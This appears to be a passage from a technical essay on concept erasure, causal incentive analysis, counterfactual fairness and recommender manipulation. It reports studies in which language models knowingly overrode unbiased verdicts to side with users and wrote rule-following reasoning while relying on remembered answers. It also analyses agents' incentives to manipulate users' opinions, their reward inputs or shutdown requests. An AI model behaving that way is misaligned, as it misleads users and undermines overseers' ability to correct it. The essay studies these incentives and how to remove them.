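Deep networks apply nonlinear steps at every layer, so they can compute an exclusive-or, and apparently they sometimes do so even when it isn't useful. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that trained models commonly contain directions from which a linear probe can read the exclusive-or of two features. LEACE would remove such a direction, but the two features would remain, and the next layer could combine them again.

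Nonlinear erasers are meant to close this gap. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on text representations with gender or race as X. In their two main comparisons, nonlinear probes still predicted X with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best of these methods. Their own method reduced the probes' accuracy to about chance. It also reduced accuracy on the main task, though less in more capable models, which seem to represent X and the task more separately.

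If probes recover X no better than chance, that is good evidence that X has been erased, but a different probe might still recover it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier nonlinear methods as offering limited guarantees of complete erasure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a method with a perfect guarantee, but it requires the distribution of the representations, which is hard to estimate from little data. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear model from recovering a variable while leaving the other information intact. In the worst case, a vector could hold X in encrypted form, and a method that cannot find X cannot remove it without damaging other information.

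### What complete erasure costs a forecaster

Suppose erasure removes all information about group from the vectors. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that when yes-or-no predictions are made from such vectors, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is yes, such as those who would repay a loan.

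Suppose the base rates are 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. A classifier with no information about group gives a yes to the same share, q, of both groups. In the first group, 70 percent should get a yes and a share q do, so the error rate is at least the distance between 0.7 and q. In the second group, it is at least the distance between 0.4 and q. The two distances sum to at least 0.3 for any q, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. Better data elsewhere in the application cannot lower this minimum.

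Overall accuracy can hide the problem. If the first group makes up 90 percent of applicants, setting q to 0.7 allows an overall error rate as low as 3 percent. At that rate, all the errors fall on the second group, where 30 percent of the answers are wrong.

The limit matters most for predictors that would otherwise be very good. In Zhao and Gordon's census data, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earned at least $50,000, so under this limit the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.197. An ordinary network's error rates already summed to 0.275. Zhao and Gordon then trained the network against an adversary, a second network trained to predict gender from the first one's vectors. A fairly strong adversary cut the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the sum of the error rates only to 0.295. A much stronger adversary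 cut the difference only slightly further, to 0.028, but raised the sum to 0.360.

A system that forecasts probabilities has a similar problem. If it has no information about which group a case belongs to, its average forecast must be the same for both groups. If that average is 0.55, the forecasts are on average 15 points too low for the first group and 15 points too high for the second. LEACE alone causes this in a linear forecaster, because equal average vectors produce equal average forecasts. So a system that must forecast well for both groups cannot have X erased from everything its forecasts use.

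Erasing X can harm a forecast much more when the forecast depends heavily on X. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information at every layer of language models. In one of them, LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions made no difference.

### Whether erased information stays gone

LEACE's guarantee holds for the data used to fit it, and further training changes the vectors. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, tested whether networks can learn image categories after an eraser removes the simplest information about them. Linear erasure consistently slowed learning. Quadratic erasure also removes information carried by products of two numbers, including the exclusive-or. It slowed learning on some datasets and sped it up on others. Erasure can therefore hinder relearning, but it does not always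 do so.

More evidence comes from machine unlearning, which changes a network's weights so that it stops producing certain facts or skills. The effect is fragile by default. *BLUR* (2025) reports that even harmless further training on loosely related text can restore some of the removed knowledge. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) found that most methods it tested lost much of their effect within one round of further training, which suggests, according to the paper, that they had masked the knowledge without erasing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) still describes current techniques as fragile.

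With some newer methods, the removal lasts longer. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a fresh network to imitate the unlearned one. The fresh network relearned the removed skills much more slowly, which suggests that the original weights had kept traces of them. With the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), models answered 3 percent of the removed questions after ordinary further training. In a harder test, they answered 5 percent at first and 15 percent after longer training. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) finds that how much of the removed material returns depends on both the unlearning method and the rule for updating the weights. With the best combination it tested, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the material.

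These experiments mostly concern facts and skills that a model can forget permanently unless later training teaches them again. An applicant's group is different because new applications contain proxies for it. Further training could teach the network to infer the group again even if erasure had removed every trace of it from the weights.

### Erasing X only from the choice

A designer who wants to use X for forecasts can split the network into two parts. One part uses the full vectors to make forecasts, and the other uses vectors with X erased to make choices. The forecasts then keep their accuracy, and Zhao and Gordon's limit applies only to the choices.

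This works only if the forecasts never reach the part that chooses. In the original lending example, the forecast is 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other, so passing it on would reveal X. If the designer withholds it, the choosing part has to estimate repayment from the erased vectors, and in effect becomes a second, less accurate forecaster. The split therefore suits forecasts used for something other than choosing. The lender could use them for its audits, and an agent's operators could receive a forecast of its shutdown without passing it to the planner.

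The choosing part also needs to stay fixed after the designer checks it. Refitting a simple linear classifier brought back most of the gender gap in the biographies, and a deep network trained on profit could use any information a linear eraser missed. After each round of training, the designer would have to refit the eraser and test it on new data with nonlinear probes, including among people with the same outcome.

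The recommender can't use this arrangement, because its choice of posts has to draw on its forecast of what the user will like.

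## Knowing a variable without responding to it

If a system has to use its forecasts to make decisions, its designer must give it access to X, or to features that carry X, and aim for non-response, meaning that the decisions would be the same if X were different. Whether she can expect non-response depends on what the objective rewards. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues show how to determine this from the arrows alone.

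One of their examples is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. It wants accurate predictions that don't treat applicants differently by race or gender. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this invented cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of her education, and that quality affects her university grade. Gender affects none of these. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is accuracy. The diagram has these arrows:

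- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

### When an observation is worth having

An observation is material if removing its information link lowers the highest expected utility any policy can reach. A variable the agent doesn't observe has value of information if adding an information link from it to the decision would make it material. This test works only for variables that the decision doesn't affect, since otherwise the new link would create a cycle.

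To judge this from a diagram, we can use a rule called d-separation, which determines whether one variable can tell us anything about another, given what we already know. The rule looks at the paths between the two variables, and a path can follow arrows in either direction. A chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) carries information unless we know B. A collider (A → B ← C) carries information only if we know B or something that B affects. The burglar alarm is a collider because burglaries and earthquakes can both set it off. The two are unrelated, but once the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Two variables are d-separated when no path between them carries information, given what we know.

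An observation is requisite if it is still connected to a utility the decision can affect once we know the decision and all the other observations. High school is requisite because nothing we know blocks its path through education and grade to accuracy. Gender has two paths to accuracy. The first runs through the predicted grade, which we know, so it is blocked. The second goes from gender to the predicted grade, back to high school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but high school is a fork, so knowing it blocks the path. Gender is therefore nonrequisite.

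Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits value of information for a variable exactly when the variable would be requisite after we add its information link. A diagram admits value of information if the variable has positive value under at least one set of probabilities and functions that fits the diagram. The variable may have no value under other sets that fit, so the test can rule out value of information but can't establish it for a particular system.

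Half of the proof follows from d-separation. If the other observations block every path from a variable to the utility, learning the variable doesn't change the expected utility of any decision, so the agent does as well without it. The other half is to show that every diagram that meets the condition has at least one example in which the variable matters. Everitt and colleagues show this with a construction they use for response incentives.

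### When every optimal policy responds

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. This requires that a change in X reach something the agent observes, and that the observation be worth using. To check both conditions at once, we delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations, which gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. The theorem is that a diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision.

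We can prove that the path is necessary by taking any optimal policy and replacing each nonrequisite observation it receives with a fixed value. The real values contained no further information about utility, so the policy remains optimal, and it now depends only on requisite observations. If no directed path leads from X to any requisite observation, changing X doesn't change anything the policy uses, so at least one optimal policy doesn't respond to X.

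To prove that the path is sufficient, Everitt and colleagues build a guessing game on the diagram. In the simplest version, a coin comes up 1 or −1, and the agent's utility is its decision multiplied by the coin. X is normally 1, and the agent observes the coin multiplied by X, so it can get a utility of 1 every time by copying what it observes. If we set X to 0, the agent observes 0 however the coin lands, so its decision can't depend on the coin and its utility would average 0. An optimal policy always gets 1 when X is 1, so at least some of its decisions must change when X becomes 0. If the path from the observation to the utility contains colliders, the game has several coins. Each collider shows whether two neighboring coins match, and the agent multiplies its observations together to work out the coin that its decision will be multiplied by.

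In the university's diagram, the minimal reduction keeps the link from high school and drops the link from gender. The path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Race has no value of information in this diagram, because high school blocks the only path from race to grade. A model can therefore have an incentive to respond to race even when adding race as an input would not improve its predictions.

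Suppose students from a good school get a grade of 80 and students from a weak school get 60. Applicants are split evenly between two racial groups, and three-quarters of one group attended the good school, compared with one-quarter of the other. A model given each applicant's school predicts every grade exactly, so race can't improve its predictions. But if an applicant had belonged to the other group, she might have attended the other school, in which case her predicted grade would have been 20 points higher or lower.

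Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the model's access to high school. Race then has no path to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. The model's best option is to predict 70 for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 100. Race now has value, because a model that could see it would predict 75 for one group and 65 for the other, reducing the error to 75.

| | Model sees high school | Model does not see high school |
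|---|---|---|
| Squared error without race | 0 | 100 |
| Squared error with race added | 0 | 75 |
| Value of information for race | None | 25 |
| Response incentive on race | Yes | No |

A designer who checks only whether the model would benefit from access to race will approve the version that uses high school, even though its predictions respond to race. If the designer instead checks only for a response incentive, they will approve the version without high school. In the diagram, that version doesn't respond to race, but it would benefit from any input that revealed race. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model's other inputs can reveal race through unanticipated correlations. If the university later adds application essays, the model may recover part of the 25 points from them, much as the lender recovered part of its lost profit from the applicant's district.

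Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that using the diagrams requires knowing the causal structure, and that the graphical tests don't measure how strong an incentive is.

### Counterfactual fairness

Fairness research has a standard close to requiring that a predictor not respond to a protected attribute. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a predictor counterfactually fair if each person's chance of each prediction would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. To calculate this for one person, we first infer the background factors that explain what we know about her. We then change her group and recompute everything it affects, including the prediction.

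The counterfactual test is stricter than changing the group recorded on an application form. In the university example, changing a student's race can change her high school, which changes her predicted grade. A model that never sees race therefore fails the test, even though changing the race on the form would not affect its prediction.

The test also requires more than data. If three-quarters of one group and one-quarter of the other attend the good school, half of all applicants might have attended a different school had they belonged to the other group, but the same shares are also consistent with every applicant switching. Telling these cases apart requires the functions that determine which school each applicant attends, and Kusner and colleagues concede that specifying them is a strong assumption.

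Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair exactly when the protected attribute has a response incentive. The proof has to cover policies that randomize, because fairness is defined by the probabilities of decisions, while a response is a change in an actual decision. Suppose an optimal policy is fair but sometimes picks at random. We can replace it with a policy that always takes whichever of the original's possible decisions comes first in some fixed order. The new policy is also optimal, and it doesn't respond to the attribute, because the original's fairness means that its possible decisions stay the same when the attribute changes.

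Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a prediction is fair if it uses only variables that the attribute doesn't affect. A response incentive, by contrast, means that the objective requires unfairness. The university's model sees gender, so it could treat men and women differently, perhaps because of a chance pattern in a small training set. Better training should remove that difference, since gender doesn't help to predict grades, but it makes unfairness by race more certain.

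### Using X so as not to respond to it

Sometimes a system has to use a variable to avoid responding to it. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer can see the color of the car but not the driver's temperament.

Suppose a car's redness equals the driver's aggressiveness plus X, and her accident costs equal her aggressiveness alone. X and aggressiveness are independent and have the same variance. An insurer that predicts costs from redness alone gives redness a weight of one-half, so raising X by 1 raises the prediction by one-half. If the insurer also includes X in the regression, redness gets a weight of 1 and X gets a weight of −1. The prediction is then redness minus X, which equals the driver's aggressiveness. Raising X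 by 1 also raises redness by 1, so the prediction stays the same.

X is valuable information here and the best policy uses it, but the prediction doesn't respond to it. The diagram still admits a response incentive on X, because the same arrows with different numbers could produce one.

Pope and Sydnor's method of averaging over X does badly by this standard. It would keep the weight of 1 on redness and replace X with its average, so raising X by 1 would raise the prediction by 1.

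The insurer loses no accuracy from the cancellation, because accident costs don't depend on X. In the university example, race does affect grades, by way of high school, so a predictor that doesn't respond to race has to be less accurate.

### Imposing non-response against the objective

By definition, if X has a response incentive, every policy that doesn't respond to X earns less than the best policy. More data and longer training therefore push the system towards responding. The designer wants that response in the case of the off switch. A designer who doesn't want the system to respond has to change the observations or the objective, or constrain the policy.

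Removing high school changes the observations and, in the numerical example, raises the squared error from 0 to 100. Carey and colleagues give an example where changing the objective could work better. A model predicts car accidents from a driver's marital status and address. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded, but not how many happen. A model scored on recorded accidents therefore has an incentive to respond to race through address. In the same diagram, address gives no information about actual accidents, so scoring the model on those would remove the incentive, though an insurer may have no way to count them.

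Constraining the policy means looking for the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a formula for this predictor under certain conditions. In its example, two students get the same prediction if they have the same intrinsic value and are equally strong relative to their own groups. The paper also proves that the extra error is no larger than a measure of the unconstrained predictor's unfairness, so the constraint adds little error when that predictor was only slightly unfair.

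People disagree about whether the university should accept this drawback. Carey and colleagues report the criticism that counterfactual fairness is too strict, because an attribute can affect a decision through a feature that is reasonable to use. A university might say that it cares how well a school prepared an applicant, regardless of why she went there. Carey and colleagues suggest combining the two tests, so that an incentive counts as unfair only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The university's original model would pass, because knowing an applicant's race adds nothing once the model has her high school. Someone who thinks the injustice is unequal access to good schools would object to that result.

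A more flexible approach is to decide which causal paths from the attribute to the prediction are acceptable and block only the others. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) helps with this decision by dividing the total loss of accuracy among the paths. It also calculates how much the gap between groups narrows for each unit of accuracy lost, so a designer can see which paths can be blocked with little loss of accuracy.

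### Telling a model to ignore X

People who use language models rarely do any of this. They put the information in the prompt and tell the model to ignore it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests whether this works. Christian and Mazor note that people are bad at ignoring what they know. In studies of hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out misjudge what they would have expected beforehand, even when warned about the effect.

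Christian and Mazor used 65 scenarios that each called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with "yes" always favoring the person. They wrote each scenario for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, which made 520 versions, and added a blind version of each scenario that mentioned neither gender nor race. The scenarios came from an earlier dataset whose wording often varied with the person's race, so Christian and Mazor rebuilt them from fixed templates.

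The tests used GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and measured each answer by the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", in logits. A shift of 1.34 logits multiplies or divides the odds by about 4, which would move a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 79 or 21 percent. The table gives the average distance between a model's answers and its blind answers.

| What the model was told | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
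|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 7.25 | 3.81 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 9.24 | 5.46 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blind ones, and directly asking the models to estimate their blind answers moved them furthest.

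These distances don't measure whether a model responds to race or gender, though. A model that said "yes" to everyone after reading the word "ignore" could be far from its blind answers without responding to race. Something like this seems to have happened. The instructions made Qwen more inclined to say "yes" overall, and they partly reduced the differences between groups. With the redacted version, race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on either model, yet the answers were still far from the blind ones. Some of the distance may come from the wording of the extra instruction. A shift in logits also doesn't always change the answer, because a nearly certain model can move several logits and still say "yes".

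The models also failed to keep race and gender from affecting their decisions, though less dramatically. Under each of the three plain instructions, both models still favored Black people, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly when it was told to ignore gender or imagine not knowing it. Some biases reversed. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men of every race by an average of 0.67 logits, but it favored women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without that information.

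### Asking a blinded copy

A language model, unlike a person, can send a redacted version of a question to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen a tool for this. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 24 percent of the time and Qwen 30 percent, but both almost never used it when told not to discriminate. Under the "ignore" instruction, the redactions were also imperfect, with gendered pronouns in 78 percent of Qwen's messages to its copy and 33 percent of GPT-4.1's.

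Christian and Mazor then wrote the redactions themselves and showed each model its copy's answer. Both models mostly adopted it. Their answers came closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and neither model significantly favored any group anymore.

The same method worked less well for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Here X is which party to a dispute is the user. The models read both sides of 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about dirty dishes, and said which side they would take. Swapping the labels "my side" and "their side" moved GPT-4.1's answers by 9.34 logits on average and Qwen's by 16.10. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other party by 5.94 logits.

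The blinded copy saw the parties labeled with random letters, such as Person D and Person Q. GPT-4.1 followed its copy's verdict 79 percent of the time, and Qwen 85 percent. GPT-4.1 followed 83 percent of the verdicts that favored the user and 76 percent of those against the user. The rates reported for Qwen, 94 and 89 percent, differ in the same direction, but they can't both be right if the overall rate is 85 percent.

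Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had seen an unbiased answer and overrode it in the user's favor. "Knowingly" may be too strong for a difference of seven percentage points, since the models also overrode many verdicts that favored the user. Still, the user's identity kept affecting the final answer after the model had received a blind one. A designer could prevent this by using the blind copy's answer directly. Changing X could then never change the output through the informed model, which is the idea behind the security property noninterference.

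Even then, the copy lacks only the information that the redaction removes. If a loan application mentions the applicant's high school, the copy can still respond to her race by using the school as a proxy, as the university's model does.

### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old models, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones. Some recent models respond less to race by default, so there is less for an instruction to correct. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested how fourteen models screen résumés. GPT-3.5-turbo called back White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favored White applicants, and most slightly favored Black applicants. The gap for GPT-5.4-mini was 0.14 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

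*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that changing a patient's race or sex changed four open models' opioid decisions about as often as repeating the same question did. The study used only six cases, so it can't rule out differences of 20 percentage points in those decisions. Both studies examined the models' decisions, so they could miss smaller shifts like those Christian and Mazor measured in logits.

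The closest test of the instruction itself involves past events. To measure how well a model forecasts, researchers often ask about events that have already happened and tell the model to use only what it could have known earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this on nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models had probably seen the answers to some of the questions in training, while the other questions resolved after every model's training data ended.

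The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap in squared error between the two sets. It closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100 percent and cited the ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments.

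Two checks suggest that the questions with known answers were not simply easier. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had an error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier. The two models did about equally well on questions that neither had seen.

The three models trained for extended reasoning had larger gaps than the other six (0.086 against 0.064), although their written reasoning broke the rule slightly less often. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewarded these models both for reasoning that follows instructions and for correct answers, so they learned to write compliant reasoning that leads to the answer they remember. In the terms used above, a reward for accuracy creates a response incentive on the remembered outcome. This explanation is a plausible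 guess, since it rests on only three reasoning models. Still, the results mean that written reasoning that appears to follow the rule is weak evidence that a model ignored what it knew.

A blinded copy wouldn't help here, because redaction removes information only from the prompt. These outcomes are stored in the model's weights, which are the same in a fresh copy. Li and colleagues recommend testing forecasts only on events that happened after the model's training data ended.

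## When an agent has a reason to influence a variable

The designers of a recommender want non-control, which means that the system has no incentive to change its user's opinions. Non-response is the wrong standard because a recommender has to respond to those opinions. Whether it has an incentive to change them depends on what its choices can affect and what it is rewarded for, and much less on what it knows.

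### Wanting control and having it

The value of control of a variable is how much more the best policy would earn if the agent could also set that variable directly. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a player who earns 1 for guessing how a fair coin landed and 0 otherwise. She averages 0.5 if she can't see the coin. Placing it heads-up herself would let her guess correctly every time and raise her average to 1, so control of the coin is worth 0.5 to her.

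A variable can have value of control only if a directed path leads from it to the utility, because influence runs only forwards along the arrows of a causal graph. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would value control of the weather because it affects his grass. He might also value control of the weather forecast, to make it more accurate. He would gain nothing from controlling whether his newspaper arrives.

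Value of control is a poor guide to what an agent will try to do, because it can be positive for variables the agent can't influence, as the weather is for Mr Jones. Carey and colleagues make the same point about a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it has no way to bring that about. The measure can also miss variables that the agent does control. Someone who wants to read and has a working light switch would gain nothing from a second way to control the lamp, so the lamp's value of control is zero, even though she presses the switch only to light it.

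A second concept, the instrumental control incentive, fixes both problems. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if it can gain utility through its influence on X.

### Changing only one effect of a decision

Carey and colleagues define this incentive with a nested counterfactual, which is one "what if" inside another. We start with an optimal policy and the decision it makes in some situation. We then work out what value X would have taken if the agent had decided differently. Finally, we give X that value but keep the actual decision in every other respect. If this changes the expected utility, the agent's influence on X affects how well it does. X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, some situation and alternative decision produce such a change.

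Everitt and colleagues describe the same test as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it in every other way. In the lamp example, the switch stays on, but the lamp is as dark as if the reader had left the switch off. She can no longer read, so she has an instrumental control incentive on the lamp.

Koen Holtman, in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives*, gives an example in which we can calculate a recommender's incentive. The system picks five posts to suggest one after another, and the user leaves the site the first time she doesn't click. She clicks each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks the first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it changes her opinion of pandas, and she then clicks every later panda post.

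Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031, or about 0.97 clicks. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 clicks, because a user who clicks the first one clicks them all. A system that maximizes clicks therefore shows pandas.

To apply the test, we take cat posts as the alternative decision. Cat posts would have left the user's opinion of pandas unchanged, so we hold her opinion fixed but still show her panda posts. She clicks each with probability 0.4, and the expected number of clicks is 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026 + 0.010, or about 0.66. This is lower than the original 2.0, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion.

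Carey compares this concept with intent. On one definition, an agent intends to influence X if, without that influence, its chosen policy would do no better than some alternative that it currently beats. The recommender meets this definition, since without the change of opinion pandas earn 0.66 clicks, less than the 0.97 from cats. Suppose instead that the user clicks a first panda post with probability 0.6. Pandas then earn 3.0 clicks with the change of opinion and about 1.38 without it. The system still has the incentive, because the change of opinion adds 1.62 clicks. But it doesn't intend the change when it chooses pandas over cats, because pandas would earn more than cats even without it. Definitions of intent also use the agent's beliefs about the world, which may be wrong, while the incentive depends on how the world actually works.

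### The test on the graph

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so changing the decision's effect on X leaves the utility unchanged. If there is a path, we can construct an example with the incentive. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and the utility is the last copy. The best decision is 1, but if X took the value it would have had under 0, the utility would fall from 1 to 0.

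The recommender's diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → model of original opinions → choice of posts
- original opinions → later opinions → clicks
- choice of posts → later opinions
- choice of posts → clicks

No path leads from the choice of posts to the original opinions, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them. It can have one on the later opinions. It can also have one on the clicks, as the designers intend.

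The system needs both sets of opinions to forecast clicks well. Using the original opinions is safe in the sense that the system can't gain by changing them, because its choice comes too late to affect them. The later opinions are just as useful for forecasting, but they lie on the causal path from the choice to the reward. The incentive can exist even if the system doesn't observe them, since the test doesn't require an arrow from X into the decision. Deleting the system's model of the user's opinions wouldn't remove the path, because the system could still discover by trial and error that panda posts earn more clicks.

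The same test applies to an off switch. Carey imagines a chatbot that maximizes the time a user spends talking to it. If the chatbot can steer the user away from asking it to stop, a path runs from its messages through the user's request to its reward. The test therefore allows for an incentive to influence the request, whether or not the chatbot would obey it.

### Predicting clicks from the original opinions

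Carey and colleagues remove the incentive by changing what earns the reward. The system now maximizes the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than her actual clicks. The posts can still change her later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward. In Holtman's example, showing pandas earns 0.66 predicted clicks and showing cats earns 0.97, so the system shows cats. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this kind of redesign.

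The operator has to train the prediction model on suitable data, or the model will learn the effect it is supposed to leave out. Suppose the training data come from 100 users who were shown a link to a panda post, and 40 of them clicked it. Those 40 then saw and clicked four more, so the data contain 200 clicks on 260 links, a rate of 77 percent. If the model predicts a 77 percent chance of a click on every panda post, panda posts look much better than cat posts, and the recommender goes back to changing opinions.

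Carey and colleagues suggest either a model that assumes posts are independent or one that learns from showing a single post to each user. The calculation shows that assuming independence isn't enough if the data come from whole sequences. With one post per user, the model would learn the correct rate of 40 percent. Holtman agrees that this would work but points out that it leaves far less training data, which could make the recommendations much worse. Operators also rarely have enough data on one person to model her original opinions accurately. They would probably have to group similar users, which makes it hard to separate the opinions people held before seeing the posts from those they formed afterwards.

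The redesign also doesn't prevent the system from influencing the user. If she clicks a first panda post with probability 0.6, the predicted total for pandas is 1.38, which is higher than the total for cats. The system therefore shows pandas and changes her opinion, although it gains nothing from the change. As Holtman notes, if every available post changes opinions, the system will change them whatever it maximizes.

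### Planning in a world that differs from the real one

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) develops the same idea for agents that act many times. The designer gives the agent two models. One describes the world the agent learns from, and the other describes a planning world that the designer has deliberately made different. The agent finds the action that would work best in the planning world and performs it in the real world.

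One of Holtman's agents has an input terminal through which people can improve its reward function over time. An ordinary agent might gain by influencing what they enter, since a different reward function could lead it to act in ways that score badly under its present one. Holtman's agent makes its plans in a planning world where the present reward function never changes, so those plans gain nothing from influencing later entries. The agent can still know that people will make changes, because that knowledge remains in the model it learns from and only the planning world leaves the changes out.

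Holtman describes the incentive as "suppressed" rather than removed. Deleting one path to the reward eliminates what he calls a direct incentive, but indirect incentives may remain along other paths.

### When other variables change with X

The redesigned recommender has to predict what the user would do if her opinions had stayed the same and everything else had happened as it did. Armstrong and Gorman argue that this prediction can fail when X is correlated with something else the agent affects.

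Their example is a mobile game that chooses each player's opponent to increase spending. It can match a newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, decides the weapon was the reason, and buys one. Here X is the newcomer's ranking of the weapons. Under the same redesign, the system maximizes the purchases it predicts from her original ranking.

In the first version, the newcomer chooses between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword. She knows at the start that they are equally good, but losing to the flashy sword makes her overrate it. Whichever opponent she faces, she learns that swords are useful, so her knowledge of the game ends up the same. With her original ranking, she would buy the cheaper sword in both cases. The system therefore gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword, so the redesign works.

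In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching an opponent use a mace also teaches the newcomer how to fight with one, so her skills and her ranking change together.

| Case | Skill she learns | Her ranking | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has a longsword | Sword | Equal | Longsword |
| Opponent has a mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Opponent has a mace, but her ranking stays the same | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

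The redesigned reward depends on the last row, which describes a case that never happens. In one model that fits the data, players buy the weapon they rank higher. This model predicts a longsword in the last row, and the manipulation stops. In another model that fits equally well, players buy the weapon they know how to use. This model predicts a mace, and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces, as it did before the redesign. Skill has become a proxy for the ranking, much as district was a proxy for group in the lending example.

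More data may include a few players whose skills changed while their rankings didn't, but these players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine one such player, an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on how this artist behaves. Armstrong and Gorman expect that in realistic cases with correlated variables, the redesign will fail to remove the manipulation, make the system's behavior unpredictable, or both.

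### The replies, and what is still in dispute

Replying to Armstrong and Gorman's post, the developers of the incentive framework agreed that an agent with no instrumental control incentive on X may still influence X as a side effect, especially when X and the utility are correlated. They said the concept describes the agent's instrumental goals, the things it would pursue as steps towards its utility. They had already renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer.

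Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating X. In the mace example, the system picks the same opponents as a manipulative system would and earns the same money from them. The developers accepted that there might be "interesting subtleties" here.

Holtman objected that Armstrong and Gorman's second diagram lets the choice of opponent affect purchases only through skill and ranking. An opponent could affect them in other ways, for example by stealing all the newcomer's possessions, which she would then have to replace. Holtman would add skill to the diagram as a separate variable and have the system predict purchases from the newcomer's original skill as well as her original ranking. The designers could do the same for any other variable they were worried about, though each addition makes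 the system worse at raising purchases. If they did this for enough variables, he suggests, picking opponents at random would be simpler.

Everyone in this exchange accepts that influence can continue after the redesign, but they disagree about how much removing the incentive helps. The theorem is correct for a reward computed from the true causal relationships. Armstrong and Gorman's objection concerns a reward computed from a learned model, which may have those relationships wrong, so it is strongest where the data can't distinguish X from its correlates. The game's designers could collect better data by using a tutorial to teach some randomly chosen newcomers to use a mace, so that they learn without a defeat that changes their ranking. It is harder to see how a recommender's operator could do the equivalent, because people often change their opinion of a subject as they learn about it.

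### Counting side effects as well

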